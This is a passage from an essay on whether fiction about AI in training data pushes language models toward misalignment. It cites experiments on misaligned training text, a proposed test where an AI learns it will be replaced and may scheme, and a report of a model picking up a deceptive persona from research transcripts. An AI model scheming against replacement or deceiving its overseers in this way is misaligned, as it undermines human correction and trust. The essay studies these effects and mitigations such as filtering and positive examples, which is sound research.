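This doesn't show that fiction has less influence than non-fiction. The main documents describe the same kinds of situation as the test questions, whereas the stories are mostly about other things, and much of their text is scenery and plot. The stories also all have good characters. To isolate the effect of fiction, someone would have to write up the same events twice, once as a story and once as a report, and train a model on each. This is affordable, since training one of these small models from scratch costs about $35,000.

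The forum post *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment* proposes a cheaper experiment. Researchers would give a model a scenario in which an AI learns it is about to be replaced, written either dramatically, as in a novel, or plainly. They would then ask the model either to write a story or to predict what would really happen. If the dramatic wording led to more scheming even in the realistic predictions, that would suggest that a habit learned from fiction was affecting how the model represents the real world. The post concedes that a test with hypothetical scenarios couldn't settle the question.

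Seed AI stories probably have little effect overall because there are so few of them. Tice and colleagues spread about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples through the training, as much text as roughly 40,000 novels, and this raised misaligned answers by six points at most. There are nowhere near 40,000 novels about machines that rewrite themselves. The AI Futures Project calls its own scenario a drop in the ocean, and for a model's general behaviour this is surely true.

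A few documents might still matter if they describe a model's exact situation. Claude 4 seems to have picked up its deceptive persona from the transcripts of one research project. In a footnote, AI Futures Project grants that if *AI 2027* proved eerily accurate, an AI might identify with the one in the scenario. Companies already use their models to help build the next ones, which puts those models in much the same position as the AI in Tice and colleagues' question about designing a successor. The stories that best match that position are about seed AI, and most of them end badly. But the training data will also contain more and more dull, factual writing about AI systems doing AI research, and nobody has tested whether a model would draw on that writing or on the stories.

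If the effect proves important, AI companies are better placed to deal with it than novelists. They could filter out stories about AI villains, though Transformer reports that this works only if the filter catches about 90% of them. They could label such stories as bad examples, which may help a model recognise unlabelled ones. They could also add examples of AI behaving well, which had a much larger effect than filtering in Tice and colleagues' experiment. One organisation has received a $5,000 grant to explore the idea of a publishing house for stories about benevolent AI.

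AI Futures Project hopes nobody ever has to rely on any of this. It compares switching on a superintelligence whose values depend on such details to locking yourself in a self-driving car that picks its destination from everything people have ever written, then begging people not to mention Death Valley.
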